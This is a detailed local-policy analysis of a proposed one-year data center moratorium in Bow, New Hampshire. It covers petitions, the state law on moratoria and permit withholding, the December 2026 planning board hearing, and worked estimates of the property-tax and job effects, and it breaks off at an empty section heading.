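Mosher's complaint applies fairly well to one of the petitions that followed. *No AI Data Center in Bow, NH*, from No Coal, No Gas, asked people to tell town officials that they didn't want AI data centers in Bow, "not now, not ever!" It lists six groups of concerns, five of them about artificial intelligence or the industry in general: biased algorithms, privacy and surveillance, harm to artists, effects on society and employment, and the treatment of underpaid workers. Only the environmental group, which covers electricity, water, noise and pollution, deals with what a data center might do to its neighbors. A planning board could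 write conditions about noise or water, but it could do very little about biased algorithms. Someone who opposes a data center for that reason has no need to wait for a year of local study.

A petition against data centers had more than 800 signatures by the end of November, according to WZID's *Bow Planning Board to hold public hearing on moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). That equals about a tenth of Bow's population. The station did not identify the petition or report how many signers lived in town, so the count doesn't show how many Bow voters oppose data centers.

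### The rally on 22 September

Opponents gathered with signs outside the Bow Municipal Building on the evening of Tuesday, 22 September, before a select board meeting. Some came from other towns. Beth Hamilton-Karas lives in Pembroke, just over a mile from the power plant. Gopalakrishnan (2026) pointed out in *Please, do not allow this to happen* that a data center there would be closer to her home than to most homes in Bow. Jane Frink came from Hooksett, the next town down the river, because she worried about water from a data center reaching her town.

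People in Pembroke and Hooksett might hear a data center's noise or live with changes in the river, but they can't vote at Bow's town meeting. The tax argument that appeals to Jobel doesn't apply to them, because the town taxes would go to Bow. Their most direct way to influence a local decision is to persuade Bow's officials and voters.

Some people who would benefit from the tax revenue also opposed a data center. Kevin and Anne McManus, who have lived in Bow for more than 30 years, said in *It was a revenue-generating power plant* (Dario, 2026) that they didn't want one even if it lowered their property taxes. A better estimate of the tax benefit might be useful to Mosher and Muriel Orcutt, but it presumably wouldn't change the McManuses' minds.

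### What was known by 2 December

Press coverage tended to make the plan sound more settled than the documents did. According to the summary of Dario's September article, public records "show" the plant's owner seeking an assessment for turning the property into a data center. The records show a request for a grid study. Kreis and the unnamed town official said the study was for a data center, and reporters inferred the location.

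The inference about the location is strong, because Granite Shore Power's address in Bow is the power plant and the property suits a data center well. But town and Eversource officials declined to identify the site when Rains asked, and Kreis didn't identify it in the post either.

The September reports did not name the company that had talked with the town or establish whether it had any agreement with Granite Shore Power to buy or lease land. They also gave no figure for water use, no end date for Eversource's study, and no construction cost, which is needed to estimate tax revenue. A recent ISO New England forecast of electricity demand, which relies on information from the companies that own transmission lines, listed one possible data center in the Boston and northeastern Massachusetts area and none in New Hampshire.

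On 2 December, the day before the hearing, the summary of *As Bow considers data center moratorium, what we know (and don't)* (Dario, 2026) still referred to "talks about a potential large data center." The residents who came to the high school auditorium the next evening would debate a pause on data centers in general, with no application to examine.

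## The proposed pause and the state law behind it

Williams (2026) reports in *Bow residents push for town vote on data center moratorium* that a new advocacy group, Protect New Hampshire from Data Centers, wanted Bow to vote on an ordinance that would stop data center permitting and construction for at least a year. The group delivered a petition to the planning board on Thursday, 5 November, and said that more than 800 Bow voters had signed it (Williams, 2026). This is almost certainly the petition that WZID mentioned later that month.

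If the group is right that the signers were Bow voters, the petition is better evidence of local opinion than the September rally, which drew people from other towns. But the signers asked for a vote on a pause, which is much less than the "not now, not ever" of the No Coal, No Gas petition. A resident who wanted more information before deciding could have signed it. The 800 signatures show support for putting the question on the ballot, but it's hard to say how many signers would support a permanent ban.

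The petition arrived in time for Bow's regular yearly round of zoning changes, so the town didn't need a special town meeting like Nottingham's. The planning board had reserved 5 November and 3 December for reviewing zoning amendments, according to the Town of Bow's *Bow Planning Board Meeting Schedule for 2026* (2025), which the board adopted a year earlier.

### What the draft would pause

This description of the draft ordinance relies on press reports rather than its text, and the reports differ on what it covers. Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Bow holds public hearing over data center development pause*, described an ordinance that would pause all data center development anywhere in Bow for one year. After the hearing, WZID described a 12-month pause on all "Large, Resource Consuming" developments.

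The first rule would stop a small server building that uses no more power than a supermarket. The second might allow that building but could stop a bottling plant or a factory that nobody in Bow has complained about. Which projects it stops would depend on how the ordinance defines "large," and WZID's reports give no threshold for power or water and mention no exemptions. If the draft has no numbers either, officials would have to decide case by case, and a developer whose project was stopped would have obvious grounds to complain.

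Supporters of the pause expect data centers to raise electricity costs, use a lot of water, make noise and harm the environment, WZID reported before the hearing. Granite Shore Power warned that under a moratorium the town could lose tax revenue, jobs and chances to redevelop the Merrimack Station site. The warning suggests that the company wants to keep the option of a data center, though it doesn't confirm that the company plans one.

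### What RSA 674:23 allows

A New Hampshire town has only the powers that the state gives it. The power to impose a temporary moratorium comes from RSA 674:23, a section of the state's code of laws, the Revised Statutes Annotated. The New Hampshire General Court's *Temporary Moratoria and Limitations on Building Permits* has the official text.

A town's voters adopt a pause "upon recommendation of the planning board." On a plain reading, a petition with 800 signatures can't replace that recommendation, so the petitioners had to persuade the board's members. One member, Kip McDaniel, has called a data center a potential "game changer" for the tax base.

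To justify a moratorium, the town must face "unusual circumstances" that affect its ability to provide adequate services and that need prompt attention. This looks like the hardest requirement for Bow, because most of the supporters' reasons have little to do with town services. Eversource delivers the electricity, so higher power bills don't obviously affect any town service. A zoning ordinance can address noise, but keeping the town quiet is not a service in the usual sense. Water use would count if a data center drew on a public supply, but the argument would be harder to make if the center took its cooling water from the river.

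The planning board could make a better case from the services Bow does run. A hyperscale data center might need a fire department with equipment and training for large backup generators or battery rooms, and its construction could bring heavy trucks onto town roads for years. The section doesn't define "services," so a court might also accept a broader reading.

The board also has to explain why the matter is urgent when no developer has applied. It can point to the 350-megawatt grid study and the "high-level discussions" that a town official confirmed. A judge could answer that a study and some conversations haven't affected any town service yet. But under another statute, if a town had to wait for an application before acting, the pause would come too late to stop that application.

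The statute allows a pause only so that the town can develop or change one of four things: a growth management process, a zoning ordinance, a master plan (the town's long-range plan for land use) or a capital improvements program (its schedule of major public spending). Studying data centers for a year would not be enough unless the work contributed to one of these. Bow would presumably work on its zoning ordinance. It may also be able to use its master plan to meet the requirement, since the planning board was already surveying residents for the plan in January 2026.

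The statute allows a town to adopt a moratorium even if it already plans to ban data centers, because changing the zoning is one of the permitted purposes. WSHU (2026) reported that Nottingham's planning board chair wanted the time to write a ban. Bow could also spend the year writing rules that allow a data center under strict conditions.

The moratorium ordinance must state the circumstances that make the pause necessary and include the planning board's written findings as an appendix. The findings must describe those circumstances and recommend a way to correct them. The ordinance must also list the types of development it covers, and the area if that is less than the whole town. If Bow's findings only repeated the petitioners' worries about electricity prices, they would be open to challenge. They would be much easier to defend if they named a town service, explained how a very large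 project would strain it and proposed specific zoning changes.

A town may, but does not have to, exempt types of development that have little or no effect on the problem behind the moratorium, or allow them with a special exception or a conditional use permit. Bow could use this to protect an ordinary business with a server room, or a manufacturer that uses more water than its neighbors but far less than the town fears.

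State law limits a moratorium to one year, so the petition's "at least a year" can only mean exactly a year. The town can adopt another moratorium only if it is based on circumstances that did not exist when the town adopted the earlier one.

Under that last rule, if voters adopt a pause in March 2027 and no developer appears that year, Bow will have used up its pause without stopping anything. The town could plausibly argue later that a real application is a new circumstance, but a developer could reply that the town knew about the possible project all along and had already taken a year to prepare for it.

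Granite Shore Power owns the site most likely to be affected, so it has an obvious reason to challenge a pause that doesn't meet these requirements. But a lawsuit may not be worth the trouble, because a one-year moratorium could easily expire before the case ended. Bow's tax case with the plant's former owner took more than four years. A developer might do better to spend the year on grid studies.

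Towns came close to losing this power in 2025. As introduced, Senate Bill 163 would have banned local moratoriums "regardless of term or circumstance" and cancelled any already in effect, according to the New Hampshire General Court's text. The Senate passed an amended version that March, retitled as a repeal of the moratorium law. The New Hampshire General Court's *SB163* (2025) shows that the bill then died on the table in the House. If legislators revived the original version and passed it in 2027, it could end a pause in Bow partway through.

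### From draft to ballot

Bow's previous round of zoning changes illustrates the process, which starts when the planning board publishes a notice of a hearing. The Town of Bow's *Notice of Public Hearing* (2025) listed nine amendments for 18 December 2025, most of them in a sentence or two, and directed readers to the town website and the Community Development Office for the full text. The purpose of the hearing was "to consider placing" the amendments on the town warrant, the list of questions for town meeting. Likewise, at the hearing on 3 December 2026, the board was considering whether to place the moratorium on the warrant, not voting on the moratorium itself or on a data center.

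Next the board revises its drafts and holds a second hearing, which in that round took place on 8 January 2026. The Town of Bow's *Unapproved Minutes* (2026) show that the wording can change between the two hearings. The December notice included a ban on dumping materials such as grass clippings near wetlands, but by January the board had removed the mention of grass clippings. It had also combined two proposals on apartment buildings in the Commercial District. An amendment on gravel pits and other excavations came up in January, although the December notice had not listed it.

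After each short discussion, McDaniel moved to place the amendment on the ballot, and the board agreed unanimously. Only one member of the public, Filipe Miranda, spoke. The meeting took 20 minutes.

The moratorium is following the same process, with much more public interest. The board planned to refine the draft and hold a second hearing on 7 January 2027, then decide whether to send it to the voters in March. The board could still narrow the category, add a megawatt threshold, or drop the proposal. If the proposal goes to the ballot, residents will vote on the board's January wording, which may differ from the version they debated in December.

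### Can a developer get in before the vote?

New Hampshire law largely prevents developers from using the three months between the hearing and the vote to apply before the rules change. Under RSA 676:12, set out in the New Hampshire General Court's *Building Permits to be Withheld in Certain Cases*, a building inspector may not issue a permit in the 120 days before a town meeting if the applicant applied after the first legal notice of a proposed zoning change and that change would justify refusing the permit if voters adopted it.

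Most New Hampshire towns vote on the second Tuesday in March. For Bow that would be 9 March 2027, so the 120 days began on 9 November 2026. The legal notice for the hearing had to come before 3 December. From the date of that notice, anyone seeking a building permit for a project the draft covers would have to wait for the result of the vote. If voters reject the pause, the inspector handles the application under the old rules.

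The section refers to changes to the "zoning ordinance" and doesn't mention moratoriums. It very probably covers them, since the moratorium law is under the heading "Zoning" in the state code and Bow is treating its proposal as a zoning matter.

A large project also needs the planning board to approve its site plan. If the board gives public notice of the application before the first notice of the zoning change, the new ordinance can't affect the application. The same protection covers a proposal submitted for design review, an early discussion of a project's layout, as long as the developer files a formal application within 12 months of the end of the review. Grid studies and talks with town officials don't qualify. The owner of Merrimack Station had no application or design review on record when Bow announced its hearing, so it didn't have this protection.

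A developer who applied after the hearing would gain very little. The planning board's 2026 calendar set application deadlines about four weeks before each meeting, and the deadline for the 17 December meeting was 19 November. If later deadlines followed the same pattern, the board could not take up a new application until January. It would then have about two months to approve one of the largest projects in the state before the vote. Even if it did, the inspector could not issue a building permit before then.

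Revising the draft could make it unclear which notice counts. If the January version covers more kinds of development than the first, a developer covered only by the January version could argue that the January notice counts. Narrowing the draft would not create this problem.

These rules give supporters a strong reason to act before anyone applies. If Bow proposed a moratorium only after receiving a formal application, the moratorium would not apply to that application.

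A one-year pause that took effect on 9 March 2027 would expire a few days before the next regular vote, on 14 March 2028, when residents could adopt permanent rules. RSA 676:12 would also cover this gap by holding back new building permits until the vote, if the board published those rules in time for a hearing in December 2027. That would leave the board about nine months to study data centers and write an ordinance.

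### Would Bow's zoning allow a data center today?

How much a moratorium would change depends on what Bow's zoning already forbids, and the usual label for New Hampshire zoning, "permissive," is confusing. NHPR (2026) reported that Canterbury, "like many towns," has "permissive zoning," meaning that the town allows any project that its ordinance doesn't explicitly forbid. New Hampshire courts appear to use the same phrase in nearly the opposite sense, for an ordinance that permits only the uses it lists.

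A data center's status under Bow's ordinance depends on whether the district where the plant stands has a use category that fits it, and on how the ordinance treats uses it doesn't list.

The 2025 hearing notice points weakly toward the courts' sense of the term. In it, the planning board proposed changing the town's table of land uses so that the Commercial District would allow apartment buildings. The town would have less need to add permitted uses if every unlisted use were allowed. But such tables often mark a use as forbidden in one district and allowed in another, and the amendment may just have changed one of those entries. It doesn't show how Bow treats a use that is missing from the table altogether.

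Granite Shore Power's warning is weak evidence that the zoning did not already rule out a data center on its land. If it had, a moratorium would take few opportunities from the company. But the company may have been thinking of other projects that use a lot of power, or of asking for an exception.

If Bow permits only listed uses and none explicitly covers data centers, a developer could argue that a data center belongs under a broader industrial or commercial use. It could also ask the town's zoning board for a variance, which is permission to depart from the ordinance in a particular case, or ask voters to change the ordinance. The moratorium would then add another obstacle to a project that was already hard to get approved. If Bow allows unlisted uses, or if a data center fits a permitted industrial use, the moratorium would be the main obstacle to an ordinary site plan review.

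The available evidence doesn't show which of these is true of the plant site. The planning board could settle the question by stating in its findings which district the plant is in and how the town would classify a data center there. Without that, voters can't tell how much protection they already have.

### If the state imposes its own pause

A statewide moratorium would solve some problems that a local one can't. Both Governor Ayotte's plan and the Democrats' bill would last longer than the one year Bow is allowed. The legislature wouldn't need to show that a data center would strain Bow's services, because RSA 674:23 limits towns, not the legislature. A state pause would also stop a developer from building in another New Hampshire town instead.

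Ayotte's plan would probably take effect later than a pause adopted in Bow in March 2027, so the town's pause would cover the months in between. It would also protect the town if the state plan failed or exempted the kind of project Bow is worried about. Both state proposals were for data centers, so they would not apply to any other large user of power or water in Bow's draft.

When a statewide pause ended, Bow would have the same zoning ordinance as before unless the planning board had drafted a new one and voters had adopted it. The extra time might make that easier, since the board could see what the state learned about energy, water and noise before setting local limits. It might also lead a volunteer board to put the work off.

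## The public hearing of 3 December 2026

The planning board held its first hearing on the moratorium at 7 p.m. on a Thursday, in the auditorium of Bow High School. The town had booked Meeting Room C of the municipal building for the equivalent hearing a year earlier, so the board evidently expected a much larger audience this time. Gopalakrishnan had described the hearing as residents' "first real chance to weigh in."

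Heather Johnston stood outside with her sign about the renewable energy park. A dozen other people with signs had gathered to denounce artificial intelligence, Wisniewski reported. Johnston's question was about what Granite Shore Power does with its land, and she could ask it without having any opinion about AI. Lyn Lull had made a similar point in September, when she told the Concord Monitor that she would prefer "a solar farm that would bring power to the grid."

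A moratorium would stop the town from approving some projects for a year, but it couldn't make the owner build a solar farm instead.

### Two accounts of the evening

WZID reported that people on both sides spoke and that a majority of those present opposed a data center. About half a dozen people from Bow wanted the town to consider one, hoping for jobs and lower taxes. The station named no speakers and didn't explain how it identified the majority, such as by speeches, applause or a show of hands. It also gave no attendance figure, so it's unclear what share of those present the half dozen made up.

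The Concord Monitor's headline, by contrast, describes "mixed feelings" about the moratorium. Both accounts can be right, because WZID described opinion on a data center, while the headline refers to opinion on the pause. An audience could mostly dislike data centers and still disagree about whether a one-year pause is a good way to deal with them. The headline may also mean only that people spoke on both sides, which WZID reported too.

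The accounts also differ on whose opinions they describe. The Monitor's headline refers to "NH residents," and its photo caption to "Bow and New Hampshire residents," so some of the audience probably came from other towns. WZID identified the half dozen who were open to a data center as Bow residents but didn't report where the opponents lived. If many opponents came from places like Pembroke and Hooksett, as some did for the September rally, opinion among the Bow voters in the room was more evenly split than the overall majority suggests, and that majority is a weaker guide to the vote in March.

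### Whether to have a data center, and whether to pause

Wormald's September column, which News From The States also carried, compared Bow's situation to a children's book in which the reader picks what happens next. The town could answer the door to the data center or shout "Go away." A moratorium would delay that choice for a year, and people can support or oppose the delay for opposite reasons.

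The most familiar position is to oppose data centers and support the pause. Supporters of Bow's petition gave reasons that fit this position fairly well.

Other opponents find a pause too weak. Town Broadcast's *Dorr Twp. approves 12-month moratorium on data centers* reported that Nick Barlow told officials at a meeting in Dorr Township, Michigan, "I don't want a moratorium," because he wanted no data center at all. In Clyde, North Carolina, several speakers asked for pauses longer than the proposed year, some for several years, according to Smoky Mountain News. A Bow resident who wants a longer pause can't get one from the planning board, because state law limits a local pause to one year. That resident would have to ask for a permanent zoning ban or support one of the plans for a statewide moratorium.

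People who want a data center can oppose a pause because it might drive the developer away. Lansing, New York, is a close parallel to Bow. A developer there wanted to put an AI data center at the former Milliken Power Station on Cayuga Lake. In a letter among the Town of Lansing's *comments received 10.28.2025* (2025), a resident who signed herself Lisa W urged officials to reject a moratorium and let the project go ahead. She wrote that the town had lost more than $1.8 million a year in tax revenue when the power plant closed, and that taxes had only risen since. Bow's plant was paying far less by the time it closed, but the half dozen residents at the hearing also hoped for tax relief.

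Their reported views don't show that they opposed the pause, however, because they said that Bow should *consider* data centers, which the town could do during a moratorium. In the Town of Lansing's *comments received 10.27.2025* (2025), Aaron Guilbeau, another Lansing resident, asked officials to keep the moratorium while they wrote laws on noise, light and the environment. He could have made that request whether he hoped the new laws would keep a data center out or would accept one that was quiet and clean.

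A third question for the planning board was whether to let the town vote on the moratorium. A resident could dislike the moratorium and still want it on the ballot, because a clear defeat by voters would settle the matter with more authority than a decision by a small board. None of the speeches that WZID described addressed the moratorium or a town vote, so its report of a majority doesn't show how many people in the auditorium wanted either one.

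### Time to write rules

The usual case for a moratorium is that a town needs time to write rules before it receives an application. Local moratoriums on data centers typically last between 45 days and a year, according to the law firm Perkins Coie (2026), and officials present them as study periods. The firm lists the subjects that officials use the time to cover:

- how far buildings must stand from their neighbors
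- noise from backup generators
- where substations go
- upgrades to transmission lines
- traffic during construction
- who pays for improvements to the grid

Bow's planning board could make real progress in a year on the distance rules, the noise rules and construction traffic. It has much less control over the grid, because state and federal regulators decide most questions about transmission lines and how utilities divide the cost. A year of local study would therefore do little for residents worried mainly about their electricity bills.

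Bow's yearly schedule is a good argument for a pause, because the town has to wait for its voters to change the zoning. If the board doesn't have permanent rules ready for the March 2027 ballot, the next regular chance is a year later. The board could try to finish them by January, but it would then be writing rules for one of the largest projects in the state over the Christmas holidays. Rochester's council didn't have this problem when it took up permanent restrictions on data centers in August without a moratorium, because it can change the zoning at any of its meetings.

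The argument depends on the board using the year, so having a work plan matters more than the length of the pause. Fahey (2026) reports in *Data center pause highlights growth debate* that the city council of Charlotte, North Carolina, unanimously passed a moratorium of only 150 days in June. Charlotte has a professional planning staff and Bow relies far more on volunteers, so 150 days would probably be too short for Bow. But a voter unsure about the moratorium could reasonably ask the board what it expects to finish by the summer.

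### The lack of an application

No developer had applied to build a data center in Bow, so a moratorium can seem strange. The vice-chair of Canterbury's planning board objected to his town's ban in the spring for much the same reason.

Other towns have acted with less cause than Bow. In Clyde, the town administrator said no company had inquired about a data center. In Nottingham, after the developer had withdrawn, residents packed the school gym and told the board they didn't want his data center "or a future one," in the words of WSHU. Bow could point to the grid study and the confirmed talks, and a pause proposed after a formal application would come too late.

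A better version of the objection is that the board will find it hard to study a project without knowing what it is. Data centers differ widely in how much water they use for cooling, and some generate their own power. Without an application, the board might spend months studying a kind of data center that no one wants to build in Bow.

The board can avoid much of this difficulty by writing limits on effects. It can set a maximum noise level at the property line, for example, without knowing what equipment a developer will choose. Limits on water use work similarly. Other rules, such as the fire protection needed for a particular type of battery, would be easier to write with a proposal to look at.

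### The reach of the wording

The phrase "Large, Resource Consuming" would define the paused projects by how many resources they use. Rochester's draft instead defined a data center by its use, as a building or campus, or any part of one, "used primarily" for storing, processing or distributing digital data through computer servers (City of Rochester, 2026). The definition includes the cooling equipment, backup generators, energy storage and utility systems that keep the servers running.

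Bow's approach has some advantages. A developer can't avoid it by calling the building something else, and it reflects the concerns of the petition's supporters, because electricity and water use matter to the neighbors whatever the building is for. It might also help the town answer a complaint that it is singling out one industry.

But it could cover projects that data center opponents would like. The renewable energy plan for the plant site included large batteries and possibly hydrogen production. Solar panels use hardly any power or water, but a large battery draws a lot of power from the grid when it charges, and making hydrogen from water takes a lot of electricity. Unless the board sets a threshold or adds exemptions, its pause could stop part of the renewable energy park that Johnston was asking about.

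Rochester's wording would avoid that problem, since a battery that serves the grid isn't part of a data center. But it would leave Bow open to other very large users of power or water. The board could combine the two approaches by pausing data centers above a certain number of megawatts. This would exempt small server buildings and the batteries, and voters would understand much more easily what they were being asked to stop.

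### The message to other businesses

Granite Shore Power's warning before the hearing was about its own site. In February, the state's Business and Industry Association had argued more broadly that the statewide pause would discourage companies that have nothing to do with data centers. That argument could count against the moratorium in Bow, where officials have spent about 15 years trying to attract business.

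Charlotte's example suggests that a place can want growth and still pause data centers. Fahey described a moratorium there as "once a nonstarter," and the council exempted projects it had already approved, so no developer lost a permit. The pause may still have hurt Charlotte's reputation, but that would take years to measure. Charlotte is also a big city that companies already want to be in, so a pause is riskier for a small town.

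How other businesses react will depend heavily on the wording. A warehouse company has little reason to worry about a pause on data centers above 100 megawatts, but a food manufacturer that uses a lot of water might well worry about a pause on "resource consuming" development, especially if it can't tell whether it counts as large. The board could answer much of this objection by narrowing the draft.

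After a petition with more than 800 signatures and a hearing in the high school auditorium, any company considering the Bow site will expect opposition, even if voters reject the moratorium. By contrast, Thomas Moulton, the developer in Nottingham, said he "didn't expect" the reaction to his plan "at all," according to NHPR.

### What an audience can show about a town

People who go to a hearing on a Thursday evening in December tend to care more about the issue than their neighbors do, and they have to be free that night. Those who would gain a little from lower taxes have less reason to go out in the cold than those who fear a constant hum near their homes. That would make opponents of data centers a larger share of the audience than of the town, though no one knows by how much.

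Some people who do come may keep quiet. When Jim Martin, a retired township official in Dorr, told the meeting that this was not the first data center in the world, the crowd answered with catcalls. WZID reported nothing like that in Bow. Still, it is hard to disagree with most of a room full of neighbors, so others may have silently agreed with the half dozen who spoke up for considering a data center.

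The majority at the hearing may still have reflected opinion in the town. In Nottingham, about 30 members of the public came to a planning board meeting on the moratorium in early July, and only a few spoke, according to NHPR. In September, 1,478 people voted on it, and about 90% were in favor. The July audience was about 2% the size of the later vote, too small to assume it represented the town, but the concerns its speakers raised turned out to be widely shared. Mike Kaplan, who voted for the pause, said the issue was "not really drawn on party lines," according to WSHU.

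Bow might be different, because it has a long history of relying on one large taxpayer and Nottingham does not. The petition is a somewhat better guide to Bow's voters than the hearing. If the same share of Bow's population voted in March as voted in Nottingham, about 2,300 people would vote. The 800 signers Williams reported would be roughly a third of them if they all turned out. That would be a strong start for the moratorium but well short of a majority, and the signers had agreed only that the town should vote on it.

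A hearing is more useful for finding problems in a draft. If one resident points out that a definition would stop a bottling plant, the board can fix the definition whether or not anyone else in the room agrees.

### The outcome

The hearing ended without a decision. WZID reported on 7 December that town officials were not making any immediate decisions about allowing a data center, though the board had no data center proposal to decide on. Officials planned to refine the draft ordinance and hold another public hearing on 7 January 2027. They would then decide whether the question was still worth putting to voters in March.

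The second hearing is routine for zoning changes in Bow and doesn't mean the board is backing away from the moratorium. But WZID's account leaves open the possibility that the moratorium never reaches the ballot.

A small board will make that choice. Six members and three alternates attended its January 2026 meeting, when Don Berube Jr. was chair, Sandy Crystall was vice-chair, and Kip McDaniel represented the select board. The membership may have changed since then. If a majority declines to recommend the moratorium in January 2027, residents will have no moratorium to vote on in March.

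## Would a data center lower taxes and bring jobs?

At the 3 December hearing, about half a dozen residents wanted Bow to consider a data center, hoping for lower taxes and new jobs. The size of any tax cut would depend mostly on the building's assessed value, and no developer has given a construction cost that could be used to estimate it. But it's possible to calculate how different assessed values would affect a household's tax bill.

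### A worked example

At a property tax rate of $20 per $1,000 of assessed value, the $2.5 billion of real estate that Kip McDaniel described to the Concord Monitor would raise about $50 million a year. At the same rate, Ronald Jobel's tax bill of about $11,000 implies a home assessed at about $550,000.

Suppose a data center adds $500 million of assessed value and spending stays the same. The $50 million would then be spread over $3 billion of property, so the rate would drop to about $16.67 and Jobel's bill to about $9,170. If the data center adds $1 billion, his bill drops to about $7,860. If it adds $70 million, which is close to what a judge decided the Bow property of the coal plant's former owner was worth in 2013, he saves only about $300. All three values for the data center are assumptions.

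The example needs two corrections. The New Hampshire Department of Revenue Administration put Bow's taxable property in 2025 at $1.99 billion, well below McDaniel's figure, and the taxes on it at $39.4 million. Because the tax base is smaller than in the example, a new building would make more difference.

The other correction weakens Jobel's argument. Of the 2025 rate of $20.05, $1.64 goes to the county and $1.21 is a state education tax. The amount Bow owes for each depends on the total value of its property, so if that value grows, the town owes more and those parts of the rate hardly change. Only the remaining $17.20, which funds the town and its schools, would fall.

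The two corrections nearly cancel out:

| Assumed value added | Saving on a $550,000 home, simple version | Saving with both corrections |
|---|---|---|
| $70 million | $300 | $320 |
| $500 million | $1,830 | $1,900 |
| $1 billion | $3,140 | $3,160 |

In the corrected version, a $500 million data center would pay about $8.3 million a year, of which about $6.9 million would go to the town and local schools. Another $600,000 would be state education tax. Bow's schools keep that money, but the state generally gives less aid to a town that raises more from this tax. According to the Town of Bow (2020), the schools received $4.6 million in state aid of this kind in 2020, which a data center could reduce.

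Bow could not raise more tax revenue by charging the data center a higher rate, because New Hampshire towns tax all kinds of property at the same rate, as Daphne Kenyon explains in a primer on the state's property taxes.

It is fairly reasonable to assume that spending would stay the same with the data center itself, because it would send no children to school, and local schools account for $12.58 of the $20.05. Adding $500 million in houses like Jobel's would take about 900 houses, and Bow's schools would have to teach the children who lived in them.

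Spending grows for other reasons, though. Bow collected about $30.3 million in property taxes in 2015, including those for schools and the county (Town of Bow, 2016), and the total has since risen by about $900,000 a year. If that continued, the $6.9 million from a $500 million data center would cover seven or eight years of increases, while the revenue from a $70 million building would cover little more than one year. Jobel's hope that a data center would hold taxes steady for a few years is therefore realistic at $500 million but not at $70 million.

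### Would Bow tax the servers?

A data center would almost certainly not lower taxes or bring jobs. Under the state's tax law, the New Hampshire General Court's *Persons and Property Liable to Taxation*, towns tax real estate, which includes land and buildings. An older version of the section on buildings also listed machinery, but the legislature has since removed it.

Power plants are an exception. Under RSA 72:8, towns tax the machinery that generates or delivers electricity as if it were real estate. Bow could therefore tax the boilers and turbines at Merrimack Station, but it probably couldn't tax a data center's servers even if they cost far more.

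The closest court case involves DirecTV, which had turned a former woolen mill in New Hampton into a station that sends programs to its satellites. The town taxed six large antennas bolted to concrete pads and dozens of backup batteries on steel racks. A lower court agreed with the town because the station couldn't operate without this equipment.

The state Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *DirecTV, Inc. v. Town of New Hampton* (Bassett, 2017). Equipment becomes taxable real estate when the owner makes it a permanent part of the land or building. The business's need for the equipment isn't enough. DirecTV could remove an antenna in about five days and use it at another site, and the building would still be useful to someone else.

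Bassett relied on a 1996 decision that telephone companies' switches and power equipment were not real estate. He also cited a case in which the court said that factory machinery counts as real estate only "in rare circumstances." Ski lifts did count in an earlier case, because the lifts and the slope they stood on were useful only together.

None of these decisions is about servers. But servers sit in racks much as DirecTV's batteries did, and their owner can unplug them and move them to another building, so Bow would have a hard time arguing that they are more like ski lifts.

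It is less certain whether Bow could tax the cooling equipment. The town could argue that pipes and pumps built into the walls are part of the building, while the owner could answer that no other business would need so much cooling. RSA 72:8 may let Bow tax a private substation, since the law covers equipment for supplying and distributing power. It exempts equipment used only in emergencies, so it probably wouldn't cover the backup generators.

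If the project had its own power plant, Bow could tax that plant's machinery as it taxed the coal plant's. The filing for the grid study leaves open how the project would get its power, so a potentially large part of the tax base is uncertain.

The tax treatment of servers matters because they can easily cost more than the building in an AI data center. If a developer announced a $1 billion project and spent $600 million of it on servers, Bow could tax roughly $400 million. Jobel would then save about $1,580 a year, half as much as if the full $1 billion were taxable. McDaniel may be right that data centers are valued highly, but residents should ask how much of that value is real estate.

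Revenue figures from other states can mislead for the same reason. Virginia lets local governments tax computer equipment, so a data center there can pay far more tax than an identical one in Bow. New Hampshire has no large data centers, so it has no local record of what one pays.

### Tax agreements and exemptions

A developer might ask for a tax break before building. New Hampshire lets a town and the owner of a renewable power plant agree on payments that replace ordinary property taxes, but this option doesn't cover data centers. It would have been available for the solar panels Granite Shore Power once planned, so the tax revenue from them would also have been negotiable.

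A data center could more plausibly get an exemption for new commercial and industrial construction. A town may exempt up to half the value that construction adds, for up to 10 years. Voters must first adopt the exemption, and they can limit it to particular parcels, such as the power plant site. Town officials then decide each case based on how much the project would benefit the public.

Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Commercial and Industrial Construction Exemption Statewide*, the developer would still owe county and state education taxes in full. But the exemption would reduce the taxes that help Bow's homeowners most. If a $500 million data center got the maximum exemption, Jobel's saving would drop from about $1,900 a year to about $1,050.

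Bow's 2020 tax forms show no property with this exemption. If the town still has not adopted it, a developer who wants it would have to win a vote separate from any vote on zoning. Residents who support a data center only for its taxes would have good reason to vote against the exemption.

### How a large assessment can shrink

A data center's value could fall if its owner left and no one else wanted a building with so much cooling and electrical capacity. It could also fall if a court decided that the town's assessment was too high.

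Appraisers often start with the sale prices of similar properties, but New Hampshire has no sales of large data centers. They would have to rely on construction costs, expected income or sales in other states. The town's and the owner's experts could dispute the assumptions behind each method, as Bow's and PSNH's experts did over the coal plant.

If Bow assessed a data center at $500 million and a court later halved that value, the owner would have overpaid by about $4.2 million a year. If the case took four years, the refund would be about $16.6 million before interest, slightly more than the $15.5 million Bow agreed to refund for the coal plant and power lines. Muriel Orcutt told the Concord Monitor that when officials overvalue a property, "we, the taxpayers, have to pay it back."

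Towns win some of these disputes. NHPR's *State Supreme Court Sides with Towns in Dispute Over Utility Taxes* reports that 60 towns defeated Eversource and the New Hampshire Electric Cooperative, which wanted the courts to value their property using a lower state appraisal.

The legislature has since set a formula for valuing local power lines and substations, which makes disputes over their value less likely. For electric companies, the formula gives 70% weight to the equipment's original cost and 30% to its value on the company's books after depreciation, then adds 3% for the use of land. It doesn't cover power plants, and the state has no similar formula for data centers.

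Bow could protect itself by assessing a data center cautiously and setting aside part of the revenue until the owner could no longer appeal. Homeowners would then save less in the first years, when they would be most eager for savings.

### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

The best local evidence on jobs comes from Thomas Moulton, the developer who wanted to build a data center in Nottingham. He estimated that the project could cost tens of millions of dollars but create only a few on-site jobs once it was running, according to Granite Post's *Nottingham data center plan withdrawn. Seacoast businessman explains why*. His low estimate is believable because he was facing heavy opposition and would have gained by promising more jobs.

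His warehouse project was also a poor model for Bow because it needed no new construction. A 350-megawatt data center would need more technicians, electricians and guards. But even if it employed ten times as many people as Moulton expected, it would probably create dozens of permanent jobs, not hundreds.

Construction would employ many more people, perhaps for several years if the owner built in stages. Construction workers value these jobs, since union members in Lowell asked their city council not to pause the data center there. But most of the jobs would be temporary, and Bow residents might not get them because specialized contractors tend to bring crews from a wide area.

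A data center's small permanent staff helps the town's budget because it would bring very few new families to Bow and few children to its schools. A factory with 500 employees might bring more of both. The case for a data center is therefore much stronger on taxes than on jobs, and a different business would probably be better for people who mainly want jobs at the plant site.

### Depending on one large taxpayer again

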